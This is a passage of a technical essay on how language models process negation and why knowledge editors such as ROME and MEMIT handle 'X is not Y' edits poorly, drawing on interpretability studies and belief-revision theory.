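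Both experiments used a 2018 architecture, a small artificial vocabulary and one kind of regularity at a time. Developers train current models on far more text, including corrections, arguments and quizzes. They also train them on questions with marked answers, and in that respect current models are closer to the fine-tuned BERT that scored 1.0 than to the BERT that scored 0.2. The experiments show that training a model to predict missing words doesn't guarantee that it learns a rule for deriving denials, but they don't rule out that it could learn one from enough text.

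### What happens when the positive fact changes

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) directly tests the other prediction. The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on 204 million tokens about a hypothetical world with 100,000 true facts. The text also contained sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences stating that a claim "is true" or "is false". The model memorised more than 90% of the facts. The researchers then edited individual facts, such as where someone called Grace Stone Coates went to school.

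If a model derives denials from positive facts, its probabilities for a claim A and its negation should satisfy

$$p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A)$$

After an edit, the model gave the new answer almost every time. Its probabilities missed this equation by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after them, where zero would be an exact match. For sentences with "is true" and "is false", the corresponding error rose from 0.40 to 0.52. So the model could learn that Coates had attended a new school without also learning to treat the sentence "this claim is true" as correct.

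The violation was about as large before the edits as after, so the model hardly linked each fact to its negation even before editing. This is what we would expect if it had stored "A" and "not A" as two unrelated sentences. But the model is tiny by current standards, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* notes that the model lacks some of the basic logical abilities of larger ones. Larger models can also go on confirming a superseded fact after an edit, but it is harder to tell whether the editor or the model causes the error.

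### Correct processing that later layers override

Researchers can also look inside a trained model for signs of inference. A model processes text in successive layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier words to the current position, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms it. The model produces its answer at the last position in the prompt.

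Zhou and colleagues used this approach to explain why "not" nearly always moved the scores in the right direction in their prompts, yet left the models right only about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, they traced "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" through roughly three steps:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether "amphibian" had been negated.
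2. Around layer 14, attention carries a representation of the whole phrase to the last position. For "not gas" it promotes "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promotes "America".
3. Neurons in later layers strengthen words that fit this representation.

They call the second step *construction*, as opposed to *suppression*, in which the model only pushes down words related to the negated one. They found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and of suppression in more than 30%. The criterion was generous, since it required only one related word among the ten most promoted in any of the layers examined. A language model judged which words were related.

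Other attention heads work against this. From about layer 17, they promote words that usually accompany the negated word, like "frog" after "amphibian". To test whether these heads cause the errors, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, by allowing the last position to look only at itself and at the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models:

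| Model | Unmodified | Late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Disabling attention adds no information to a model, so the extra correct answers must come from something it already computed. Accuracy on the positive prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer in question, so the change doesn't simply push every answer from "frog" towards "mammal". The gains are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues report the best layer for each model. About a third of the negated prompts still had the wrong answer, so late attention isn't the only problem.

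### Suppressing one answer and promoting a favourite

Yoon and colleagues studied facts about particular people and places, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. When "not" appears in a question about the capital of Spain, attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" from the word "Spain" attend less to that word. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer restricted to cities. The neurons behind the answers the model tends to give then promote candidates such as "Paris".

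The model moves away from "Madrid" and towards a default city. It neither looks up a stored denial nor uses "Madrid" to work out which cities remain. Yoon and colleagues contrast this shift with accounts of human negation in which people use the original meaning to decide what to exclude.

The process was weaker but still active when Gemma wrongly repeated its answer. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the answer changed, and from 38% to 17% when it didn't. Yoon and colleagues then took 606 cases of repetition and doubled the effect of "not" on 256 of the neurons, which stopped Gemma from repeating its answer in 41% of the cases.

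In three of the four models, they found that these heads did not support the original answer more strongly in the failed cases. In the fourth, Gemma 3-4B, the support was weaker in the failures. One might have expected stronger support in the failures, because they had linked repetition to confidence. It is therefore fairly well established that the correction is too weak in these cases, but not why the original answer is so hard to override.

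Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a competing process, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the correction itself. Both could be right, because their prompts differ. "Not a gas" leaves only a few alternatives, which a model could learn as associated words, much as BERT learned antonyms. But "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, and none stands out as the opposite of Madrid.

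### Training a model on its own exaggerated response

The training method that Yoon and colleagues derived from this diagnosis is called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. ("Logits" are the scores that go into softmax.) Let z(x) be the model's scores for the first token of its answer to a plain question, and z(x_not) the scores for the negated version. The method extends the change between them:

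$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\,\big[z(x_{\text{not}}) - z(x)\big], \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

At β = 1 this is the model's ordinary response to the negated question, and larger values exaggerate it. The method picks the smallest β at which some other token beats the original answer by at least *m*, the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the plain question. It caps β at 20.

In the earlier example of a repeated answer, "Madrid" led "Paris" by 6 points and "not" shifted the difference by only 4. Reversing that lead, so that "Paris" is 6 points ahead, takes a shift of 12, which requires β = 3. Reversing a 3-point lead in the same way would require only β = 1.5. The model therefore has to learn a larger correction when it was more confident in "Madrid".

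Softmax turns the exaggerated scores into a target distribution p̃, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{not}}) \,\|\, \tilde{p}\big) + 4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$$

The first term measures how far the model's answers to negated questions are from the target, and the second penalises any change in its answers to plain questions. The method greatly reduced repetition. Accuracy on the plain PopQA questions stayed at about 22%, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

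The training data did not specify which cities are not the capital of Spain. The targets came entirely from Gemma's own scores, so the improvement is good evidence that Gemma had been underusing a response it already had. It is weaker evidence that Gemma can identify which answers to exclude. When the original answer was also the one Gemma favoured for negated questions, the method raised the answer change rate only from 34% to 40%, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers lowered it to 19%.

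### Comparing a claim with a statement in the prompt

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied a task in which the model doesn't need to remember any facts. The prompt gives an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to label the claim true, false or impossible to determine. Their hypothesis is that models compute something equivalent to

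$$r = m \cdot p_{\text{assumption}} \cdot p_{\text{claim}}$$

Here *p* is the *polarity* of a sentence, +1 if it affirms an event and −1 if it negates one. The factor *m* is 1 if both sentences have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. A result of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. For John's visit, the result is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim is about PlaceB, *m* is 0, so the result is 0 whatever the polarities are.

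Doan and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini by copying parts of each model's internal state from one prompt into another. Replacing the part that tracked whether the polarities agreed changed the answer as predicted more than 99% of the time, as long as the sentences were about the same event. In prompts whose correct answer was "unknown", replacing both this part and the part that tracked whether the events matched produced the predicted "true" or "false" in 63% to 99% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% when they replaced only one. The part for polarity, which they had identified using only "did not", also worked for "never" and even "failed to".

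However, only three of the seven models passed all the preliminary tests. The part for polarity also stopped working reliably when copied from a prompt about mismatched events into one about matching events, so it may not represent agreement in general. Still, the results make it hard to argue that language models of this size have no usable representation of negation.

But the formula doesn't yield the inference about capitals. If the assumption is "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and the claim is "Paris is the capital of Spain", the objects differ, so *m* is 0 and the answer is "unknown". This open-world reading is right for visits, since John can visit two places, but wrong for a functional relation such as a country's capital. Doan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap with "No one visited PlaceA", which rules out a visit by John even though the subjects differ. A model could therefore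 handle every "not" in their task correctly and still be unable to infer that Paris is not the capital of Spain from the fact that Madrid is.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that answers a negated question wrongly may lack the knowledge or may fail to use it. For ordinary facts, failure to use it is common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as *encoded* if a model can usually reproduce it when given the text that precedes it in the original Wikipedia passage. They count it as *known* only if the model usually answers each of four differently worded questions about it correctly, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning first let models recall 40%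 to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors in 16 open models. Negated questions seem an even clearer case of a model failing to use a fact it has. Yoon and colleagues counted a repeated answer only if the model had already answered the plain question correctly, so it evidently knew "Madrid". Their training method and Zhou and colleagues' experiment both improved the answers without supplying any facts.

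Those who think that something is missing can reply that a model can know that Madrid is the capital of Spain but lack the rule that a country has only one capital, or fail to connect the two. The models trained from scratch often accepted both a claim and its negation. Gemma didn't reliably take the excluded answer into account when choosing a substitute, which is odd if it knows which cities are not the capital of France.

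The research on recall doesn't settle this either, because Calderon and colleagues tested facts that Wikipedia states. No passage is likely to state that Ulaanbaatar is not the capital of Spain, so a model has no such statement to reproduce. A correct denial would fall into their category of "inference without encoding", which they treat as less reliable because some such answers may be educated guesses.

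I think the answer depends on which question the model got wrong. Answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" is mostly a failure to use knowledge. The model has just shown that it can give the answer it needs to avoid, and "not" does push it away from that answer. Answering "Yes" to "Is Paris the capital of Spain?" would be better evidence that the model lacks knowledge, particularly if it also says "Yes" for Madrid.

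In a more decisive experiment, researchers would teach a large current model an invented fact with only one correct answer, such as the capital of a fictional country. They would ask true-or-false questions about cities that the training text never paired with that country, then change the capital and ask again. Repeating the test with a relation that allows several answers, such as languages spoken, would show whether the model rejects other answers only when it should. None of these studies ran this experiment on a large model.

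## Whether an edit to "X is not Y" says what the model should believe

Suppose a model answers that a certain painter was born in Rome, and a reader who has seen her birth certificate reports only that this is wrong. A developer who wants to correct the model faces a difficulty before choosing any method, because it isn't clear what the model should answer afterwards. The difficulty can be set out as a short argument:

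1. An edit is well-defined only if it settles what the model should answer afterwards.
2. "X is not Y" rules out one answer and leaves many.
3. So a negated edit settles too little to be well-defined.

If the argument is sound, no editor can pass or fail a test of negated edits, because nobody can write the answer key.

### Many possible worlds

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* calls this the problem of many possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way things could be. In its example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in any of several places, with little reason to prefer one. The researchers expect the same problem whenever an edit denies something that used to be true. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the world most similar to the actual one. That works for some suppositions, but for others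 it is unclear which world is more similar.

Affirmative sentences can also leave open what the model should believe, so the word "not" isn't really the source of the trouble. The same paper gives the example of learning from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both men could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Some negated facts, on the other hand, leave no alternatives open. "Elizabeth I had no children" fully answers the question of who her children were, and if a relation has only two possible values, denying one establishes the other. Premise 2 is therefore true of only some negated facts, such as those about birthplaces, where ruling out Rome leaves thousands of towns.

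### Conditioning on "not Rome"

Many remaining answers need not be equally likely. Say the model gives the painter's birthplace as Rome with probability 0.60, Milan 0.25, Turin 0.10 and elsewhere 0.05. The standard way to take in the news that she wasn't born in Rome is to *condition* on it, which means setting Rome to zero and dividing the other probabilities by what is left:

$$p(o \mid \text{not Rome}) = \frac{p(o)}{1 - p(\text{Rome})}, \qquad o \neq \text{Rome}$$

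| Birthplace | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.60 | 0 |
| Milan | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Turin | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The denial leaves many possibilities open, but together with the model's earlier probabilities (its *prior*), it determines how likely each one is. It also determines the probabilities for related questions. If "elsewhere" means outside Italy, the probability that she was born in Italy falls from 0.95 to 0.875. Deleting "Rome" from the softmax calculation and leaving every other score unchanged would give the same table.

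All of this depends on trusting the prior, and the prior is what put Rome first. If the model had good evidence about the painter and merely guessed wrong between Italian cities, Milan is a sensible second choice. But it may have confused her with an Italian namesake, in which case Milan and Turin came from the same mistake. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such a mix-up. A sound ranking would be wrong about Rome 40% of the time, and a mixed-up one nearly always. The discovery that Rome is wrong therefore raises the chance of a mix-up:

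$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.40} \approx 0.22$$

Milan's probability is then about 0.49 instead of 0.625, and the model can't make this adjustment from its list of cities alone.

The prime minister's address shows another weakness of conditioning. A model might give 10 Downing Street a probability of 0.999, Chequers 0.0004 and Buckingham Palace 0.0002. Conditioning would raise the last two to 40% and 20%. The arithmetic is correct, but it magnifies differences so small that training would have done little to make them accurate.

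Conditioning is also meant for corrections, where the world stayed the same and somebody was wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes this from *updating*, where the world has changed. Its example is an agent who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She can conclude that there is no magazine if she is told that there is a book, but not if she is told that someone has since put a book on the table. "The painter was not born in Rome" is a correction, but "Messi no longer plays for Paris Saint-Germain" is an update. If a model's second choice for Messi's team was Barcelona because he used to play there, conditioning on the news would make it give Barcelona as his current team.

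### Relations with several right answers

The table above also assumes that the painter has exactly one birthplace. For a multi-valued relation such as languages spoken, suppose a model's probabilities for the four combinations of Italian and French are these:

| | Speaks French | Doesn't speak French |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaks Italian** | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Doesn't speak Italian** | 0.05 | 0.25 |

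The probability that the person speaks French starts at 0.40. When we learn that the person doesn't speak Italian, we keep only the bottom row, and the probability of French falls to 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. A cloze probe could suggest the opposite. If the same model completes "She speaks ___" with "Italian" at 0.60 and "French" at 0.30, removing "Italian" and renormalizing raises "French" to 0.75. Only one word can fill the blank, but a person can speak both languages, so a developer can't infer the right adjustment from the cloze probabilities.

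Editing datasets blur this distinction. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* points out that CounterFact treats "actor" as the only right answer for Tom Hanks's profession, although a Google search lists 13. If Tom Hanks were not an actor, the other 12 would be as likely as before, or perhaps a few of them would be less likely.

### Can models do the updating themselves?

A developer could put the denial in the prompt and let the model work out what follows. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) is somewhat encouraging. It compared models from five families, all trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the general rule behind conditioning.

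More consistent updates can still be inaccurate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models hypotheses, prior probabilities and evidence in two test environments, and compared their updates with exact ones. The models' updates diverged substantially from the exact ones after only a few pieces of evidence, and relying on them cut the final success rate by at least 30%. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap in all three models tested that way, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. However, these tests supplied the priors. In the painter example, a model would have to supply its own prior, and if that prior were bad, its conclusion could be wrong even if its arithmetic were accurate.

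### Settling the verdict and leaving the question open

Premise 1 is easier to dispute. It assumes that after a successful edit the model must be able to answer "Where was she born?", but a developer could instead ask the model to judge a single claim. The edited model should answer "false" when asked whether she was born in Rome, and it should no longer give Rome as the answer to the open question. It doesn't have to do anything more. People often hold beliefs of this kind, as when a juror is sure that the defendant didn't do it but has no idea who did.

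This specification is clear enough to score, but weak. A model would pass if it called every proposed birthplace false, or if it said for no reason that the painter was born in Tokyo. A fuller specification would require the model to keep accepting that she was born somewhere, leave unrelated facts unchanged, and answer the question of where she was born with either "I don't know" or the reweighted probabilities. The developer has to choose between those two answers, because "she was not born in Rome" doesn't determine which one the model should give.

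Training can also change a model's open answer without changing its verdict, as the edit to Grace Stone Coates's school did in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Training a model to call "born in Rome" false could change the verdict and leave the open answer as it was.

### Expansion, revision and contraction

Philosophers and computer scientists have a theory of what it means to change one belief and keep the rest in order. The dominant version is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences K that already contains everything that follows from it. Write Cn for "all the logical consequences of". The theory has three operations:

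- **Expansion** adds a sentence and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p contradicts K, the result is inconsistent and implies every sentence whatsoever.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to stay consistent.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.

Two equations connect revision and contraction. The *Levi identity* builds a revision in two steps, by giving up the opposite belief and then adding the new one:

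$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The *Harper identity* runs the other way, and defines contraction by means of revision:

$$K \div p = K \cap (K * \neg p)$$

Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, describe giving up a belief p as opening one's mind to the possibility that p is false. The agent should therefore drop exactly the beliefs she would no longer hold if p turned out to be false.

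Now let p be "the painter was born in Rome". "Believe that she was not born in Rome" is a request for K ∗ ¬p. "Stop believing that she was born in Rome" is a request for K ÷ p. By the Levi identity, the second request is only the first half of the other. Suppose the model fully believes p and considers Milan and Turin the next most plausible cities, with nothing to choose between them:

| Operation | Possible birthplaces | Born in Rome? | Born in Italy? |
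|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rome | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Revision by "not born in Rome" | Milan, Turin | "No" | "Yes" |
| Contraction by "born in Rome" | Rome, Milan, Turin | "I don't know" | "Yes" |
| Expansion by "not born in Rome" | None | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Which request is appropriate depends on the new evidence. A birth certificate from another city is a reason to deny that the person was born in Rome. Learning that the only source for Rome is unreliable is a reason to suspend belief, since the source may still be right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then learns that the book is a historical novel. She should stop believing on the basis of the book that Cleopatra had children, but she should not conclude that Cleopatra had none.

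Language models have trouble with a related distinction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. After each model answered, they withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. When B also had the highest score, B was still the right choice, but the models chose it only 46.7% of the time. When another candidate had the highest score, they chose correctly 93.1% of the time. Many of the models apparently treated the loss of one reason for B as a reason against B.

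### What the theory settles

Under AGM, a revision by ¬p succeeds if the new set contains ¬p and is consistent. In the painter's case, the set contains "she was born in Milan or Turin" but neither disjunct. AGM allows this, so Premise 1 is false by AGM's standards.

Part of the argument still holds, because the sentence alone doesn't fully determine the outcome. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learns that it is in Brazil. She must give up at least one of her three original beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of how reluctant the agent is to give up each belief, known as *epistemic entrenchment*. Nobody has such a ranking ready for a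 language model, and Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers limited guidance on where one should come from.

But affirmative edits also depend on background beliefs, as the news about Massaguassú, which is affirmative, shows. If that dependence made an edit ill-defined, moving the Louvre to Rome would be ill-defined too. A negated edit differs because it can leave the edited question itself open, as well as the related ones.

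The theory has a counterpart to the standard edit, which exchanges one object for another. This operation, called *replacement* and written K[p/q], removes p and adds q. Contraction is the special case K[p/⊤], where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, such as "either it is raining or it isn't". In principle, then, an editor that needs a target could be given ⊤. But a model could learn to produce that sentence and still believe that the painter was born in Rome.

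Contraction is also harder than denial to express in probabilities. One could mix the old distribution with the one conditioned on "not Rome", by analogy with the Harper identity. Mixed half and half, Rome gets 0.30, Milan about 0.44, Turin 0.175 and elsewhere about 0.09. But the request doesn't specify the proportions. Milan also now ranks first, as it does after a denial, so a test that records only the top answer would give the same result for contraction and denial.

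### Stating which beliefs stay fixed

If the edit is missing a set of background beliefs, a developer could supply them along with it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose this for knowledge editing in general in *EVEDIT*. They count a model as knowing something if it gives the right completion a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some ε below 0.5. The beliefs that stay fixed during an edit are its *deduction anchor*. The *editing boundary* contains everything that follows from the anchor together with the new fact, and the model must give up any old belief that conflicts with anything inside the boundary.

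In their view, earlier researchers left the anchor unstated and so relied on one of two bad defaults. With an empty anchor, nothing follows from an edit except paraphrases of it. The other default keeps every belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict, which fails because beliefs can jointly conflict with an edit. For example, an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo is compatible with the tower being in France, if Tokyo is there too, and with Tokyo being in Japan, if the tower is there too, but not with both beliefs together. Negated edits have the same problem. "Not born in Rome" contradicts neither "she was born in that hospital" nor "that hospital is in Rome" alone, but it contradicts the two together.

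Liu and colleagues prove that keeping all such beliefs leads to a contradiction, which implies every statement. A language model can't give two conflicting answers more than half the probability each, so they expected it to become uncertain instead. They tested this by falsely telling models that one city was near another in a different country, then asking which country the first city was in. The models were less certain than without the false statement, and the drop in certainty seemed larger in models that reason better.

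Their remedy is to describe an event instead of stating a bare fact. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write events for edits from CounterFact, so that each description would imply what had changed and what hadn't. Frozen models answered related questions with more certainty when given the event than when given only the fact. For the painter, "a clerk in Turin registered her birth as Roman by mistake" would suggest Turin, while "her biographer invented the Roman childhood" would leave the city open. Either description gives the model much more information than "not Rome" does.

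For each edit, Liu and colleagues also wrote one question that the event leaves undecided, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. Negated edits often call for this answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions and answers it had generated from the event descriptions. Its answers became more consistent with the edits, scoring 0.52 on an automatic scale, compared with 0.35 before editing and 0.74 when the model could read the event in its prompt. However, it recognised only 32% of the undecided questions, and only 30% of its "I don't know" answers were correct. All the edits replaced one object with another, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a negated edit. It does suggest that a model can learn a new fact more easily than it can learn to recognise what it doesn't know.

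### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

In an artificial world, researchers can write the background beliefs themselves and calculate exactly what an edit should change. This is the purpose of the invented world in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, where some facts depend on others. Someone's school, for example, makes certain occupations more likely. The researchers built an ideal Bayesian agent that learned from the same text as their language model by counting how often each object appeared. To predict an occupation, it considers every school the person might have attended and weights each by its probability:

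$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school}) \; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

They treated an edit as additional evidence, with just enough weight to bring the agent's probability for the new fact to at least 0.95. Then they edited the language model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights for 40 steps, and compared its answers with the agent's on 5,000 test cases:

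| Agreement with the ideal agent | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same person or thing | 93% | 76% |
| A dependent fact whose answer should change | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% |

After the change of school, for example, the model should have changed Coates's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The 1% figure comes from only one editing method and a very small model.

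None of these edits was a denial, but the same setup could easily score one. The agent would set the probability of the denied school close to zero, rescale the others, and work out the occupation with the same formula. Every question would have an exact right answer, however many schools remained. This seems to me the best reply to the many-worlds argument, because it shows that a negated edit has a precise meaning wherever someone can specify the prior. Nobody can specify the prior with much confidence for real facts about real people, and the poor results on dependent facts suggest that a language model wouldn't follow it reliably even if somebody could.

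### Are there beliefs to edit?

Everything so far assumes that a language model has beliefs of its own, which *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives several reasons to doubt. A model trained on the writing of many people may be simulating those people, in which case it is unclear whose belief about the painter an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database, which has no aim to stay consistent. Even if a model has beliefs, it may never have learned to revise them, since its training text doesn't change over time. An edit that raises the probability of a few words looks more like further training in text prediction than like revising a belief.

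The paper also gives reasons to think that models may count as having beliefs. Training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent, which may be enough. Models also sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which is at least a rudimentary form of weighing evidence.

Degrees of belief raise a further difficulty. A model can express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80% sure. An edit to one may leave the other unchanged. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's probabilities don't measure the strength of a belief at all, because they aren't probabilities of propositions.

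That objection applies to the painter. The 0.60 is the probability of the word "Rome" in one particular blank. "The Italian capital" makes the same claim but has its own probability, and "Rome" could also be the start of "Rome, Georgia". Setting the probability of "Rome" to zero and rescaling the rest would be correct conditioning, but the model might still answer "yes" when asked whether she was born in the capital of Italy.

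## What knowledge editors do with a negated sentence

To teach a model that a painter was not born in Rome, a developer using a standard editor has to supply a sentence such as "The painter was not born in Rome" and name "Rome" as the edit target. This is a *negated edit*. Whether it can work depends on how the editor uses the sentence to change the model's weights.

The dominant editors belong to a family called *locate-then-edit*. They look for the layers and the word in the sentence that matter most for recalling a fact, then change weights in those layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that several of these editors solve the same equation with different settings, so one description covers most of them.

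### Locating a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the approach with an editor called ROME. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown ___" three times. The first run was ordinary. In the second, they added random noise to the subject, "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

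Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, *feed-forward blocks*, the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each layer, mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that when a model processes the end of a name, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add stored information about the subject, and that attention in later layers then copies the summed information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

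### Key, value and weight change

A feed-forward block first computes a list of numbers called the *key*, **k**, and then multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The model adds the result to its internal state. Knowledge editors treat W as a lookup table in which **k** identifies the subject and W**k** holds information about that subject.

In one CounterFact edit, the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit target is "English". ROME makes this edit in three steps:

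1. **Compute the key.** ROME gives the model short texts that consist of a few random words followed by "Danielle Darrieux". It reads the key at the last token of the name and averages over the texts, because the words before a name affect its key.
2. **Find the value.** ROME leaves the weights alone and replaces the block's output at the end of the name with a vector **v**. It adjusts **v** until the model completes the prompt with "English", and the result is the value **m**:

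$$\mathbf{m} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_{\mathbf{v}}(\text{English} \mid x_j + \text{prompt})$$

Here the *x*ⱼ are random opening words. ROME also adds a term that keeps the model's completions of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were before the edit.

3. **Change the weights.** The editor looks for a small change Δ that makes W map **k** to **m**. In the version used by MEMIT, a successor to ROME, the objective for a single edit is

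$$\min_{\Delta} \; \|(W+\Delta)\mathbf{k}-\mathbf{m}\|^2 + \sum_j \|(W+\Delta)\mathbf{k}_j - W\mathbf{k}_j\|^2$$

The second term protects other knowledge, by penalising any change in the output for a sample of other keys **k**ⱼ. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solve this problem exactly. Write **r** = **m** − W**k** for the change the edit needs to make and C for the sum of the products **k**ⱼ**k**ⱼᵀ. The solution is

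$$\Delta = \mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{k}^{\top}(C + \mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{\top})^{-1}$$

MEMIT applies the same formula to thousands of edits at once and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

With a little algebra, the formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key **k**′:

$$\Delta\mathbf{k}' = \frac{\mathbf{k}^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}'}{1+\mathbf{k}^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}\;\mathbf{r}$$

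If **k**ᵀC⁻¹**k** is 9, the edited name receives 9/10 of the intended change. A name whose key is slightly similar, with **k**ᵀC⁻¹**k**′ = 0.5, receives 1/20 of it. An edit therefore affects a prompt to the extent that the prompt produces a key similar to the edited name's.

### Why "not" comes too late

The models in question read from left to right. Each position can draw on earlier words but never on later ones. Consider these two prompts:

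> The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is
>
> The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not

The affirmative and negated sentences are identical up to the end of the name. The model therefore computes the same key at "Darrieux" in every layer, and the edited weights return the same value. If the edit adds a vector that promotes "English", it adds that vector whether or not "not" follows.

The word "not" can still affect the answer after the edit, because the model processes it before answering and attention in later layers could use it to make "English" less likely. But the edit aims to give "English" a very high probability, and unedited models already tend to repeat their high-probability answers after "not".

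The same reasoning applies to a negated edit. If the training sentence is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the key is unchanged. Only the value can differ, because the editor now searches for a vector that makes the model output "English" after "is not". One such vector might represent English as a language that she did not grow up with. Another might promote "English" regardless of the sentence's meaning. Both satisfy the objective, which has no term for the model's output after "is" alone.

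Better protection of other knowledge doesn't help with negated prompts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) modifies the weight change so that it has no effect on a set of protected keys. This works well for other people's mother tongues, but the negated prompt about Darrieux has the same key as the positive one, so protecting that key would cancel the edit.

Making two edits, one for each prompt, runs into the same problem. Suppose a developer wants "French" after "is" and "English" after "is not", and the editor finds a separate value for each, **m**₁ and **m**₂. Both values belong to the same key, so the weight change that minimises the squared error moves the output for that key towards their average, (**m**₁ + **m**₂)/2. A single value may work for both prompts, because later attention can extract different information from the same vector, as it does for prompts about a person's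 birthplace and profession. None of the editors described here trains its value this way.

Diffusion language models don't have the left-to-right restriction, because they fill in masked words using the context on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) found that the first attention layer of one such model, LLaDA-8B, already carries the wording of the relation to the subject's position. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation, the layer kept 84% of its effect on recall. A "not" after the name could therefore change the key in a diffusion model, although the paper studied paraphrases and reversed questions, not negation.

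### When the negation comes first

In "It is not true that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is ___", "not" comes before the name. Attention can carry it forward, so the key at "Darrieux" may differ from the key in the positive sentence. This may happen early enough to matter. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and in Llama 3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues could tell by layer 4 whether a word was negated. But their "not" was right next to the word it negated, whereas here it applies to a whole clause.

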